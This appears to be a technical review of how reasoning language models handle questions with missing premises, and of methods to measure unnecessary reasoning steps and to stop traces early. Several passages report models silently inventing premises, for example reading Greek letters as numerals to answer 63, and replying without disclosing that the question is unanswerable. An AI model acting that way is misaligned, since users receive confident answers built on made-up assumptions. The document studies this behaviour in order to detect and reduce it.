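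This is a real intervention, and it needed strikingly few examples, only 50. But Fan and colleagues don't describe a comparison model trained on 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to sound questions, so the effect could come from DeepSeek-R1's general style rather than its handling of flawed questions. Imitation also can't explain how DeepSeek-R1 acquired the behaviour. Fan and colleagues propose that the behaviour arises during reinforcement learning and then spreads through distillation, but they tested only the second step.

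Tsvilodub and colleagues provide broader evidence by comparing six reasoning models with conventional versions of the same models. The conventional models were better at abstaining than at answering, mostly because of four of the pairs, while the reasoning models were better at answering. Accuracy at answering relative to abstaining was higher in the reasoning models by 1.67 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 1.54 to 1.80), a factor of about five in the odds.

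Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes both the poor abstention and the longer traces. The direction of this effect matches the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found, but the comparison has weaknesses. The gap between correct answers and abstentions can widen because a model answers more questions correctly, even if it abstains as often as before. Developers may also change the training data and other settings between the two versions of a model. The before-and-after test by Shi and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it follows the same model through a known course of training. In tests by Ma and colleagues, reasoning training helped a small Llama model explain contradictions, so it does not damage every way of handling a flawed question.

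### The self-doubt explanation

In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) attribute much overthinking to repeated checking of information that is already correct. They used a language model to classify the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to three sets of mathematics problems, and it labelled more than 80% of responses in each set as overthinking. The share with self-doubt was about 60% on competition problems but only 5.9% on GSM8K. All of these problems had answers, so the figures don't show what happens when a premise is missing.

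The word counts collected by Fan and colleagues are more useful for flawed questions. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's averages on GSM8K problems. The last two columns divide the counts by its average response length, since a longer text contains more of almost every word.

| Words | Per response, intact | Per response, number deleted | Per 1,000 tokens, intact | Per 1,000 tokens, number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
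| "alternatively" | 1.7 | 16.9 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| "perhaps", "maybe", "might" | 4.3 | 44.7 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| "wait" | 3.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| "check" | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Much of the raw increase in "wait" comes from the output being longer, and "check" becomes rarer relative to length. The words that increase most are those that introduce a new possibility. This looks more like a search for a reading that would make the question answerable than repeated checking of correct information.

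The traces fit that description. In the one about Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 considered whether sales tax was involved, whether the question was a trick, and whether an earlier problem in the same set had stated the discount. Another model, s1.1, was asked to evaluate "((γ)) + Ξ", with no value given for either letter. It tried the number of letters in "gamma", then the positions of the two letters in the Greek alphabet, which gave 17. It settled on their values as Greek numerals, 3 and 60, and answered 63.

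Some traces do repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues show one in which the model, asked about an undefined operation ⊗, keeps quoting the same phrase from the problem. After one repetition it suggests that information is missing, and after the next that the operation might be associative. Fan and colleagues also report that similarity scores between paragraphs were slightly higher on average for flawed questions than for intact ones, and varied much less (a variance of 0.0008 against 0.0079). They take the lower variance as further evidence of repetition. However, the difference in variance may be partly an artefact, because fewer responses to intact questions were probably long enough to be scored, and averages over fewer responses vary more.

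Peng, Ding and colleagues suggest that a model doubts itself because it defers too much to the user and has a "strong desire to please". This idea, drawn from a theory of how people compare themselves with others, remains a conjecture. Their only test was a prompt telling the model to check whether any information was missing and, if none was, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On the GSM8K problems with a number deleted, the prompt raised one distilled model's abstention rate from 32.5% to 73.7% and cut its average response from 1,552 tokens to 327.

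So the models can abstain far more often than they do by default. But the prompt combined a check for missing information with a request for brevity, and either could have produced the shorter responses. The prompt also didn't always reduce self-doubt. On intact GSM8K problems, the share of responses with self-doubt rose from 5.9% to 17.2%. The researchers suspect that the early check caused the rise.

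### Does the text of a trace reveal why a model carries on?

Fan and colleagues write that models do not "dare" to abstain. Kambhampati and colleagues object to describing models in such human terms. Models learn from human writing, so their traces contain phrases that people use when they hesitate or realise something. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's traces, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that writing "aha" changes nothing in the model except that its next step has one more token to work from.

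The researchers' main evidence comes from small models they trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples contained the steps of a standard search algorithm, followed by the path it found, so the researchers could check every step a model wrote. Whether the steps were valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on examples in which the steps belonged to a different maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the examples had mismatched steps and dipped only when the training set mixed matched and mismatched ones. The steps a model writes can therefore improve its answer even when they have nothing to do with the problem.

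A maze solver trained from scratch differs greatly from a large language model, but the group reports a similar result for pretrained Llama and Qwen models trained to answer questions. Incorrect traces paired with correct answers worked better than correct traces did. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable, but they object to relying on that interpretation when deciding whether to trust an answer. They explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself.

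If they are right, fear of abstaining and a wish to please don't explain the behavior, because the only evidence for them is the wording. "Self-doubt" can still describe a pattern in the text. Gu and colleagues offer some evidence that this pattern need not reflect uncertainty in the model's predictions. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. On flawed questions, average entropy was 0.36 for the original model and 0.63 after training with their full method, which produced much shorter responses. The original model's longer responses were therefore more predictable per token. Repetition could also explain this, since repeated text is easy to predict.

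The objection does not undermine the measurements of behaviour. Flawed questions produce longer responses and more tentative words whatever those words mean, and the training experiments of Shi and colleagues compare final replies without interpreting a trace. The forced answers also remain valid evidence, because they show what the same model would have replied at an earlier point. The detection rates, however, show only how often a response mentions missing information, and a mention does not prove that the model has reached a conclusion that should govern its reply. On this view, the gap between detection and abstention is less puzzling, because training that scores only the final answer never requires the reply to agree with statements about the question in the trace.

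The maze experiments also suggest that models may write long traces for flawed questions because the questions are unfamiliar, rather than because of the flaw itself. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for mazes with no walls between start and goal, in many cases until it ran out of space. These mazes were easy but unlike anything in its training. Questions with a missing premise may also be rare in the training of reasoning models. Comparing them with sound but equally unusual questions would help to separate the two explanations, but the studies of missing premises compare them with ordinary questions.

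## How can one tell that a reasoning step was unnecessary?

Researchers test whether a reasoning step was unnecessary by interrupting the trace, or by deleting or altering the step, and checking how the answer changes. They need such tests because the length and wording of a trace don't show whether a step was necessary. Some also weigh the benefit of a step against the computation it uses. These tests can give different results for the same trace, and most rely on the assumption that the question has an answer.

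### When the answer stops changing

One test looks for the point after which the answer no longer changes. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut a trace after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and made the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use the same method and give a formula. Let Aᵢ be the forced answer after i sentences of a trace with n sentences, so that A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change comes at

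t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ },

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. Everything after sentence t* + 1 counts as unnecessary. Liu and Wang's convergence ratio, the share of the trace that the model needed, is (t* + 1)/n. If the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences, the ratio is 0.7.

Liu and Wang tested a version of Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The ratio was most often near 0 on factual questions, around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH problems, and near 0.9 on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Reasoning therefore rarely changed the answer to a factual question, while on the hardest problems the answer usually settled near the end of the reasoning.

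Datta and colleagues tested several models on four tasks. Forced answers often change for a sentence or two and then change back, so the researchers also did a second count that ignored these brief changes. On mathematics problems, this lowered the average number of changes for Qwen3-4B from 7.15 to 1.64. The table gives that model's results from the second count.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
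|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 | 43.1% |
| Mathematics | 23.5% | 1,193 | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 44.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 | 56.6% |

Their main findings are that the answer changed on only 32% of questions and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures depend heavily on the mix of tasks. On mathematics, the answer changed on about three questions in four. The token averages also appear to leave out traces in which the answer never changed, since all of such a trace would count as coming after the last change. If so, the average for choosing a tool is based on about a dozen traces out of 1,000.

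On three harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the last change, far more than one would expect from Liu and Wang's ratio of 0.9. The two studies used different models, and Liu and Wang report the most common share of sentences, while the other study reports average shares of tokens.

A settled answer can still be wrong. One of Liu and Wang's examples is a GSM8K problem about Carlos, who plants a lemon tree for $90. Each year the tree bears 7 lemons, which sell for $1.50 each, and costs $3 to look after. The problem asks how many years it will take before Carlos starts earning money. The model calculated 12, checked its work and answered 12. Liu and Wang present the check as redundant. But after 12 years Carlos has only earned back the $90, so the intended answer is probably 13, and the trace needed one more step even though the check didn't change the answer.

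### Deleting steps

Suppose that a trace does include that step. The answers in this table are made up, but a competent model could plausibly give them.

| Step | Forced answer after this step | Final answer if only this step is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seven lemons at $1.50 bring in $10.50 a year. | 9 | 13 |
| 2. Care costs $3, which leaves $7.50. | 12 | 13 |
| 3. 90 / 7.50 = 12, so 12 years pay back the cost. | 12 | 13 |
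| 4. That is only break-even, so earning starts a year later. | 13 | 13 |
| 5. Check: 13 × 7.50 = 97.50, which is more than 90. | 13 | 13 |
| 6. The answer is 13. | 13 | 13 |

Here t* = 3, so the convergence test counts steps 1 to 4 as necessary and gives a ratio of 4/6, or 0.67. Deleting any single step doesn't change the answer, because the other steps repeat or imply whatever it contributed. A test that deletes one step at a time therefore counts all six steps as unnecessary, although deleting all six would leave the model guessing.

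Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* by deleting steps cumulatively. They discard any step that reveals the answer, cut the trace at the earliest point from which the model can answer correctly, and then keep deleting steps as long as the model can still answer correctly from the rest. In the lemon tree trace, this procedure removes steps 5 and 6 first. It can probably remove steps 1 and 2 as well, because step 3 already contains the $7.50, but it has to keep steps 3 and 4.

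The two tests agree about steps 5 and 6 but disagree about steps 1 and 2. The convergence test measures how much the model had to write before it could answer, while the deletion test measures how much of the finished text it needs to read. The model may have needed to write step 2 to produce step 3, even if it no longer needs step 2 to answer.

Nikankin and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a shortened trace T still works. Sufficiency is the share of five forced answers that are correct. Attainability is

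1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace)),

where PPL is perplexity, which is higher for text that the model considers less probable after the question. T scores 1 if it is as probable as the full trace and 0 if it is as improbable as the correct answer with no reasoning. Both measures must reach 0.8. Without the second, a trace consisting only of "The answer is 13" would pass. Attainability might also bring step 2 back into the lemon tree trace, since an unexplained $7.50 is less probable.

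The researchers applied this to five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that each model solved with reasoning and usually failed without it. Even after the cut removed everything beyond the earliest sufficient point, only 18% to 31% of the steps had to stay. Smaller sufficient sets may exist, because the search doesn't try every combination. Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33%, so the result depends little on choosing carefully which steps to delete.

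Deleting a step leaves the later steps in place, including any that depend on it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the step and has a model rewrite the rest of the trace, k times. The step's score is the share of these new versions that a second model rejects, and the method drops steps with low scores. This shortened traces from Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model, from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on GSM8K and from 9.2 to 5.1 on MATH. Traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, went from 50.3 steps to 11.0 on MATH.

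On AIME problems, the average Qwen2.5-72B trace fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The procedure shortens only traces that reach the correct answer, and just 16.7% of the AIME traces did, so the average may consist mostly of traces it never touched. The small drop therefore may not mean that hard problems need nearly every step.

### Do a model's activations reveal which steps matter?

A step's importance is hard to judge from its text. When Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether steps could be removed, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on the model's activations was right at least 80% of the time. The probe used only the step and what came before it, so the activations contain information about a step's importance before the model has written anything that relies on that step. Without the earlier steps as context, accuracy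 fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The 80% figure probably overstates the probe's performance somewhat. The researchers left out steps they had deleted late in the search, so the probe only had to sort the clearer cases. They also trained it on labels from a method that uses the model's internal signals, which makes the comparison with a text-only judge slightly circular, although they ran a control with other labels.

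### Measuring the effect on the answer's probability

Deletion classifies a step as either removable or not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how strongly a step affects the answer. They change the numbers in the step by small random amounts, force an answer and record how far the probability of the model's original answer, y*, moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

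N = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-thinking score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the answer needs the step, and S measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the other steps give little support. The check in step 5 of the lemon tree trace adds almost nothing when the earlier steps are sound, but it can help the model reach the right answer when they are wrong. If steps 1 to 4 are intact, altering the check might lower the probability of the answer 13 from 0.95 to 0.94, so N = 0.01. If those steps contain errors, the same change might lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.15, so S = 0.25 and the score is 0.13.

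Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened in this way. Its average trace on MATH fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper reports the reduction as 66%, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained.

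A step that misleads the model can score as high as a useful one, because the formula ignores the direction of the effect. And because the model has to answer immediately, a useful step may score close to zero if it sets out a plan that only helps several steps later.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

None of these tests puts a price on a step. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, which presents an analysis tool called TRACE, defines overthinking as reasoning that continues beyond the point where

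ΔPerformance / ΔThought < ε.

ΔThought is usually one more sub-thought, a self-contained passage that includes an answer, and ε is the smallest gain that justifies adding it. The researchers applied the definition to problems that involve counting hundreds or thousands of days on a calendar. Qwen3-235B's accuracy was 63.25% after eight sub-thoughts, 62.05% after nine and 52.87% when it reasoned without interruption. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 84.76%, 85.06% and 83.84%.

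Both models pass the cut-off after the eighth sub-thought, but the researchers chose ε after seeing these results. They set it at 0 for the larger model and 1 for the smaller one, whose ninth sub-thought still raised accuracy by 0.30 points. They also ignored an initial drop in accuracy. The definition makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide how large a gain in accuracy justifies more reasoning.

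Accuracy here is an average over many questions, so it can show that a ninth sub-thought rarely helps, but not that the ninth sub-thought in a particular trace was useless. The average is the fairer measure for checks, because a check that finds no error looks unnecessary in its own trace, but checking may be worthwhile if one check in twenty catches a mistake. The paper also uses this definition to derive rules for stopping a model while it is reasoning, such as stopping after repeated checks.

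### Why a valid step can be unnecessary

A step is valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps, and necessary if the answer depends on it. Tools that score reasoning steps mostly measure validity. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) inserted true but redundant steps into worked solutions of GSM8K problems and tested whether these tools rejected them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM kept 84% of the exact duplicates and 87% of the circular steps. ReasonEval-34B, which also scores redundancy, kept 78% of the duplicates but only 3% of the irrelevant steps.

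Lee and Yu's measure scores a step on how much it repeats the previous one, how closely it relates to the question, how much information it contains for its length and how much it changes the meaning of the text so far. It rejected every exact duplicate, but it also flagged about half of the original human-written steps, nearly always because they were wordy enough to merge with a neighbouring step. Deleting steps that made little progress lowered accuracy by 5.38 percentage points, which suggests that the reasoning still depended on some of them. Merging such steps into shorter ones, and deleting only repetitive or irrelevant ones, cut 31% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.91 points.

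A valid step can also be unnecessary because the answer does not depend on it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, link each step to the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, and call a step off-path if no chain of links connects it to the answer. Step 5 of the lemon tree trace is off-path, since step 6 follows from steps 3 and 4. They measure a trace's inefficiency by how much the model draws on earlier text to write off-path steps, so even a short trace can be inefficient. In their tests, this inefficiency was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

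### What breaks on ill-posed questions

Sufficiency, the replacement score and TRACE's accuracy all require a correct answer, which a missing-premise question doesn't have. Nikankin and colleagues studied only problems that the model had solved, so their probe results and their estimates of how many steps can be removed don't apply to ill-posed questions.

The convergence test and the true-thinking score use the model's own final answer instead, so they still produce numbers on an ill-posed question, but those numbers can be misleading. In the problem about Kyle's book with the discount deleted, if the model guesses $26 before reasoning and never changes its answer, the convergence ratio is 0. The whole trace then counts as unnecessary, including any sentence that points out the missing discount. Such a sentence would be the most useful one in the trace, even though it had no effect on the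 reply. On a contradictory question, the forced answer may keep switching between values supported by different pairs of statements, so a late change isn't necessarily progress.

The true-thinking score can rank an invented premise above a correct observation. Suppose that the trace assumes a discount of 25%. Changing this to 30% moves the price from $26 to $27.86, so the assumption scores high and counts as true thinking. A sentence noting that the question gives no discount has no number to change, and if the model ignores the sentence, rewording it would also make little difference, so it would count as decorative. These scores accurately reflect which steps determined the reply, but anyone who shortened the trace by cutting low-scoring steps would delete the evidence that the question was flawed.

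One remedy is to look for the right kind of reply instead of a correct answer. Tong and colleagues sort replies to missing-premise problems into five kinds: a silent guess, an openly stated assumption, an abstention, an answer in terms of the unknown, and a request for the missing fact. Several of these can be acceptable, so a switch from "cannot be determined" to 19.50 / (1 − d) shouldn't count as a change of answer. A researcher could then force a reply after each step and find the point from which every reply acknowledges the missing premise. Liu and colleagues come close to this test by collecting forced answers. The test works only for evaluation, however, because the researcher has to know in advance that the question is flawed.

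### Counting what follows the first recognition of a gap

A simpler substitute is to count everything after the first recognition of missing information as unnecessary. Fan and colleagues argue from their definition of a missing premise that an ideal system would stop once it recognised that the premises don't determine a unique answer. If sentence r of n is the first to recognise the gap, the unnecessary share of the trace is 1 − r/n. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that recognition took at most about a quarter of the trace, but they are more cautious, saying only that the rest might be redundant.

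This measure needs only a judge that can recognise the relevant sentence, with no answer key or forced replies. But even when the question really is flawed, later steps can be useful. The model may check whether another sentence supplies the missing fact, work out what to ask for, or derive the formula 19.50 / (1 − d), which Tong and colleagues prefer to a plain refusal. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* uses a judge that gives credit if a model tries out different possibilities for the missing information or guesses how the gap arose. The first-recognition measure would count all of these steps as unnecessary.

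The measure has a more serious weakness when the model wrongly concludes that information is missing. In the complete version of the school enrolment problem, a model might write that the number of chemistry students is missing, then notice that chemistry has twice as many students as physics and arrive at 110. The measure would count the entire solution as unnecessary.

Abstentions in final replies give only a minimum for how often models wrongly suspect that an intact problem is unanswerable, because they leave out every false alarm that a model corrected before replying. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the reasoning models abstained on at most 1.4% of intact GSM8K problems. Gemma-2-27B, a conventional model, abstained on 11.5% of intact MATH problems. The reasoning models' rate may be so low because they kept reasoning after a false alarm, and the first-recognition measure would count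 that reasoning as unnecessary.

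## How can a statistical test detect useless reasoning from words of uncertainty?

A single statement that information is missing is weak evidence of a flawed question, because the model may correct itself a few lines later. Many such statements close together are stronger evidence. Xie and colleagues used this idea to build a test that runs while the model is writing. It tracks how often uncertain phrases arrive and stops the trace when they arrive much faster than they do on well-posed questions.

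The test detects signs that a question is ill-posed, which are only indirect evidence that further reasoning would be useless. It only requires phrases of uncertainty to be more common when a question is flawed, so it doesn't depend on the interpretation that Kambhampati and colleagues object to, that these phrases reflect anything like human doubt.

The method starts with a list of phrases, which the researchers built once. A practitioner then calibrates a stopping rule by running the model they plan to deploy on well-posed questions. The rule checks each new trace every 250 tokens. It can be either a renewal test, which relies on an approximation, or a conformal rule, which has a proven limit on its false positive rate.

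### The list of uncertain phrases

To find the phrases, the researchers gave 200 GSM8K problems to four models from the Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek families, each problem in an original and an unanswerable version. In one original, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The unanswerable version keeps only the final question, which asks how much she makes every day at the farmers' market. The four models produced 800 pairs of traces.

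The researchers removed punctuation and very common words from the traces but kept negations such as "not". They then counted every sequence of two, three or four words and trained random forests to tell the two kinds of trace apart. A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees (500 in this case) and scores each word sequence by how much it helped to classify the traces. The researchers trained five forests on overlapping parts of the data and kept the 740 sequences that scored above average in all five.

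Before training, they had also removed near-duplicate phrases. If a short phrase almost always occurred inside a longer one, they kept the short one unless it left out a negation. For example, they kept "not provide enough information" instead of "provide enough information", since the two have opposite meanings.

Many of the 740 sequences, such as "original problem" and "play words", don't express uncertainty. A random forest's scores also don't show which kind of trace a sequence is more common in, so a high-scoring phrase could be a sign of a sound question. The researchers therefore kept only sequences that contained one of a set of chosen words or word stems, which left 102 phrases in three categories:

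| Category | Some of the words and stems | Example phrases | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | "cannot", "impossible" | "cannot determine", "answer cannot" | 34 |
| Speculation | "guess", "assum", "forgot", "intend" | "forgot include", "educated guess" | 14 |
| Insufficiency | "missing", "lack", "not specif" | "missing information", "not specify" | 56 |

The numbers add up to 104 because some phrases belong to more than one category.

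This filter discards phrases that might have helped the classifier, but it makes the rule easy to inspect because a practitioner can read the phrases that caused it to stop a trace. The filter is imperfect because "answer cannot" would also match "the answer cannot be negative", a normal remark in a sound solution.

The main list leaves out phrases that the researchers could classify only by words such as "maybe", "alternatively" and "wait". Models also use these words on hard, well-posed questions, so including the phrases could make a hard question look flawed.

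A program counts arrivals by looking for the longest listed phrase that starts at each word. After a match, it skips ahead at least five words, so a sentence with several overlapping phrases normally counts once.

The list may work best on obvious flaws. Janet's question without its story lacks every number, while the problem about Kyle's book lacks only one. A model might describe a single missing number in different words, or not mention it at all.

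### Why calibrate only on well-posed questions?

Models express uncertainty at different rates, so each needs its own calibration. Xie and colleagues calibrated each model on its traces from another 200 GSM8K problems, separate from those that had produced the phrase list. Reusing the same traces would have made uncertain language look rarer than it is, because the selection favours phrases that happened to be rare in those sound traces. The rule would then have stopped reasoning on too many well-posed questions.

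Calibration needs only well-posed questions, because the false positive rate depends only on them. This is a practical advantage over the probe of Liu and colleagues, which needs both well-posed and ill-posed questions for training. The uncertainty-phrase method did use ill-posed questions to build its list of phrases, but a practitioner can reuse that list with another model. If a user leaves something out in an unforeseen way, the rule may miss it, but its false positive rate doesn't change.

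Both rules use only the trace, not hidden states or token probabilities, so Xie and colleagues describe them as compatible with proprietary models used through a provider's interface. They work with such models only if the provider shows the trace as the model writes it and lets the customer interrupt.

### The renewal test

Xie and colleagues treat uncertain phrases in a well-posed trace as a renewal process, which is a series of events separated by independent random gaps that all follow the same distribution. The usual example is replacing a lamp's bulb each time it burns out.

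Let m be the average gap between phrases, in tokens, and s² the variance of the gaps. The practitioner estimates both from the gaps in all the calibration traces together. If N phrases have appeared in the first t tokens of a new trace, the test computes

Z = (N − t/m) / √(t s²/m³).

The numerator is the number of phrases minus t/m, the number expected on a well-posed question. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, the typical size of its random variation. For a long enough trace on a well-posed question, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

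The lecture notes *Renewal processes and Poisson process* sketch a derivation of the denominator. The position of the nth phrase is the sum of n gaps, so it has mean nm and standard deviation s√n. At an average rate of one phrase per m tokens, a shift of s√n tokens corresponds to s√n/m phrases. Substituting n = t/m gives √(t s²/m³). Ross (2005) points out in *Renewal Theory bits and pieces* that the variance can't be t s²/m, as one might guess, because that is in squared tokens and a count has no units.

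Suppose that m and s are both 500 tokens and that the model has written 1,000 tokens. The expected number of phrases is 1,000/500 = 2, and the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 500² / 500³) = √2 ≈ 1.41.

With five phrases, Z = (5 − 2)/1.41 = 2.12. With six, Z = 2.83. Whether either value stops the trace depends on the cut-off, which depends on how many times the trace will be tested.

### Correcting for repeated checks

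For a single check with a 5% false positive rate, the cut-off would be 1.645, since a standard normal variable exceeds that value 5% of the time. But the test checks the trace every 250 tokens, and each check is another chance of a false positive. With eight independent checks at this cut-off, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

The Šidák correction, which the statistician Zbyněk Šidák published in 1967, makes each check stricter. If each of c independent checks has a false alarm rate of α′, the chance that none of them gives a false alarm is (1 − α′)ᶜ. Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving gives

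α′ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/c).

For α = 0.05 and c = 8, α′ is 0.0064 and the cut-off is about 2.49, so the test stops the trace at six phrases in 1,000 tokens (Z = 2.83) but not at five (Z = 2.12). Without the correction, five would have been enough.

The number of planned checks is the maximum trace length in tokens divided by 250, rounded down, so a maximum of 2,000 tokens gives eight checks. Nobody knows in advance how long a new trace will be, so Xie and colleagues use the median length of the calibration traces.

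### How accurate is the renewal approximation?

Xie and colleagues call the renewal theory a practical approximation rather than an exact guarantee. Several of its assumptions fail, and the resulting errors are not all in the same direction.

The checks aren't independent, because each one covers all the text since the start. In the example, the correlation between Z at 1,000 tokens and Z at 1,250 tokens is √(1,000/1,250), or about 0.89. If the first check gives no false alarm, the next is less likely to give one. The Šidák correction therefore overestimates the risk of a false alarm from repeated checks, so the test is stricter than necessary.

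Using the median as the maximum length makes the cut-off too low for longer traces. About half of the calibration traces are longer than the median, so similar traces in deployment would face more checks than the correction allows for. A 4,000-token trace would face 16 checks and need a cut-off of about 2.73 instead of 2.49.

The normal distribution is also a poor fit when few phrases have arrived. Ross suggests it needs about 30 expected arrivals, even when the gaps are fairly regular. The example has only two expected arrivals, and reaching 30 would take 15,000 tokens.

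This error is easy to calculate if the gaps follow an exponential distribution, whose mean equals its standard deviation, as in the example. The lecture notes prove that the count then follows a Poisson distribution with mean t/m. With a mean of 2, the chance of six or more phrases is 1.7%, more than twice the intended 0.64%. Yet the overall chance of a false stop across the eight checks is about 5.5%, close to the 5% target, because the correction for repeated checks is too strict and offsets most of the error in the normal approximation. The two errors may not offset each other in real traces.

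The estimate of m introduces another error. The researchers pool only the gaps between consecutive phrases and leave out the text before the first phrase and after the last. A 2,000-token trace with two phrases ten tokens apart therefore contributes a single gap of ten tokens, although it averages one phrase per 1,000 tokens. If a trace has fewer than two phrases, they use its whole length as one gap, which they acknowledge is an underestimate. When the estimate of m is too low, the test's expected phrase count is too high for sound traces, so it stops fewer of them. This may partly explain why the renewal test had a lower average false positive rate than the conformal rule in the researchers' experiments.

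The most serious problem may be that the test assumes all gaps are independent and follow the same distribution. A model that mentions one difficulty will probably mention it again soon, so phrases are likely to come in clusters. Some well-posed questions also produce more uncertain language than others, and pooling the gaps hides these differences. If a hard question has twice the average rate of phrases, the expected count at 1,000 tokens is 4 instead of 2, and the chance of six or more under the Poisson model is about 21% at that check alone.

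### The conformal rule

The second rule, which Xie and colleagues call Maxwise, avoids these assumptions by comparing whole traces. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from the ranks of calibration scores instead of an assumed distribution.

At each check, the rule divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. A trace with two phrases in its first 250 tokens, three in its first 500 and still three after 750 has densities of 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004. Its score is the highest of these, 0.008. Calibration then works as follows:

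1. Compute the highest density, Mᵢ, for each of the n calibration traces.
2. Sort these values from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the kth smallest value as the threshold, τ.

The rule stops a new trace at the first check where its density exceeds τ. For n = 200 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so k = 191. If all the maxima differ, nine of the 200 calibration traces have a maximum above τ.

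A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration traces, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. With only 18 traces and a 5% limit, k would be 19 but there is no 19th value, so the researchers set the threshold to infinity and the rule never stops anything.

The two rules respond differently as a trace grows. Suppose that sound traces are 2,000 tokens long and match the earlier example, with exponential gaps averaging 500 tokens. With 200 such traces for calibration, the conformal threshold would almost always be 0.008, the density of exactly two phrases in the first 250 tokens. The table gives the smallest number of phrases that would stop a trace under each rule, using the true m and s for the renewal test.

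| Tokens so far | Expected phrases | Renewal test | Conformal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 9 | 17 |

Densities vary most near the start, when one extra phrase makes a large difference, so early text largely determines the conformal rule's threshold, which stays the same for the whole trace. The renewal test's threshold falls as the trace gets longer, because a sustained excess is less likely to be chance. In this artificial case, the conformal rule is slow to react if a model starts to express uncertainty only late in its trace. Real traces differ from the example, and the conformal rule had slightly higher average power in the researchers' mathematics experiments.

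### What exchangeability means

The limit on the conformal rule's false positive rate depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables as exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in any order. Here, this means that if someone shuffled the 200 calibration traces with one new well-posed trace, nothing about the traces would help to identify the new one.

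Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool of questions. Exchangeable variables can depend on each other. If a provider picks one of two model versions at random and uses it for all 201 traces, every trace carries information about the others, but their order still doesn't matter. If the provider switches versions after calibration, the traces are no longer exchangeable.

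### Proof of the false positive limit

Suppose the new well-posed trace runs to its natural end, and let Mₙ₊₁ be its highest density. The rule would have stopped the trace at some check if and only if Mₙ₊₁ > τ, so the false positive rate is the probability that Mₙ₊₁ > τ.

1. Rank all n + 1 maxima from smallest to largest, and break ties at random. Under exchangeability, the new trace is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
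2. Suppose that Mₙ₊₁ > τ. Since τ is the kth smallest calibration value, at least k calibration values lie below Mₙ₊₁. The rank of the new trace is then at least k + 1.
3. Only n + 1 − k ranks are that high, so the probability that Mₙ₊₁ > τ is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which equals 1 − k/(n + 1).
4. Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at most α.

For n = 200 and k = 191, the limit is 10/201, or 4.98%.

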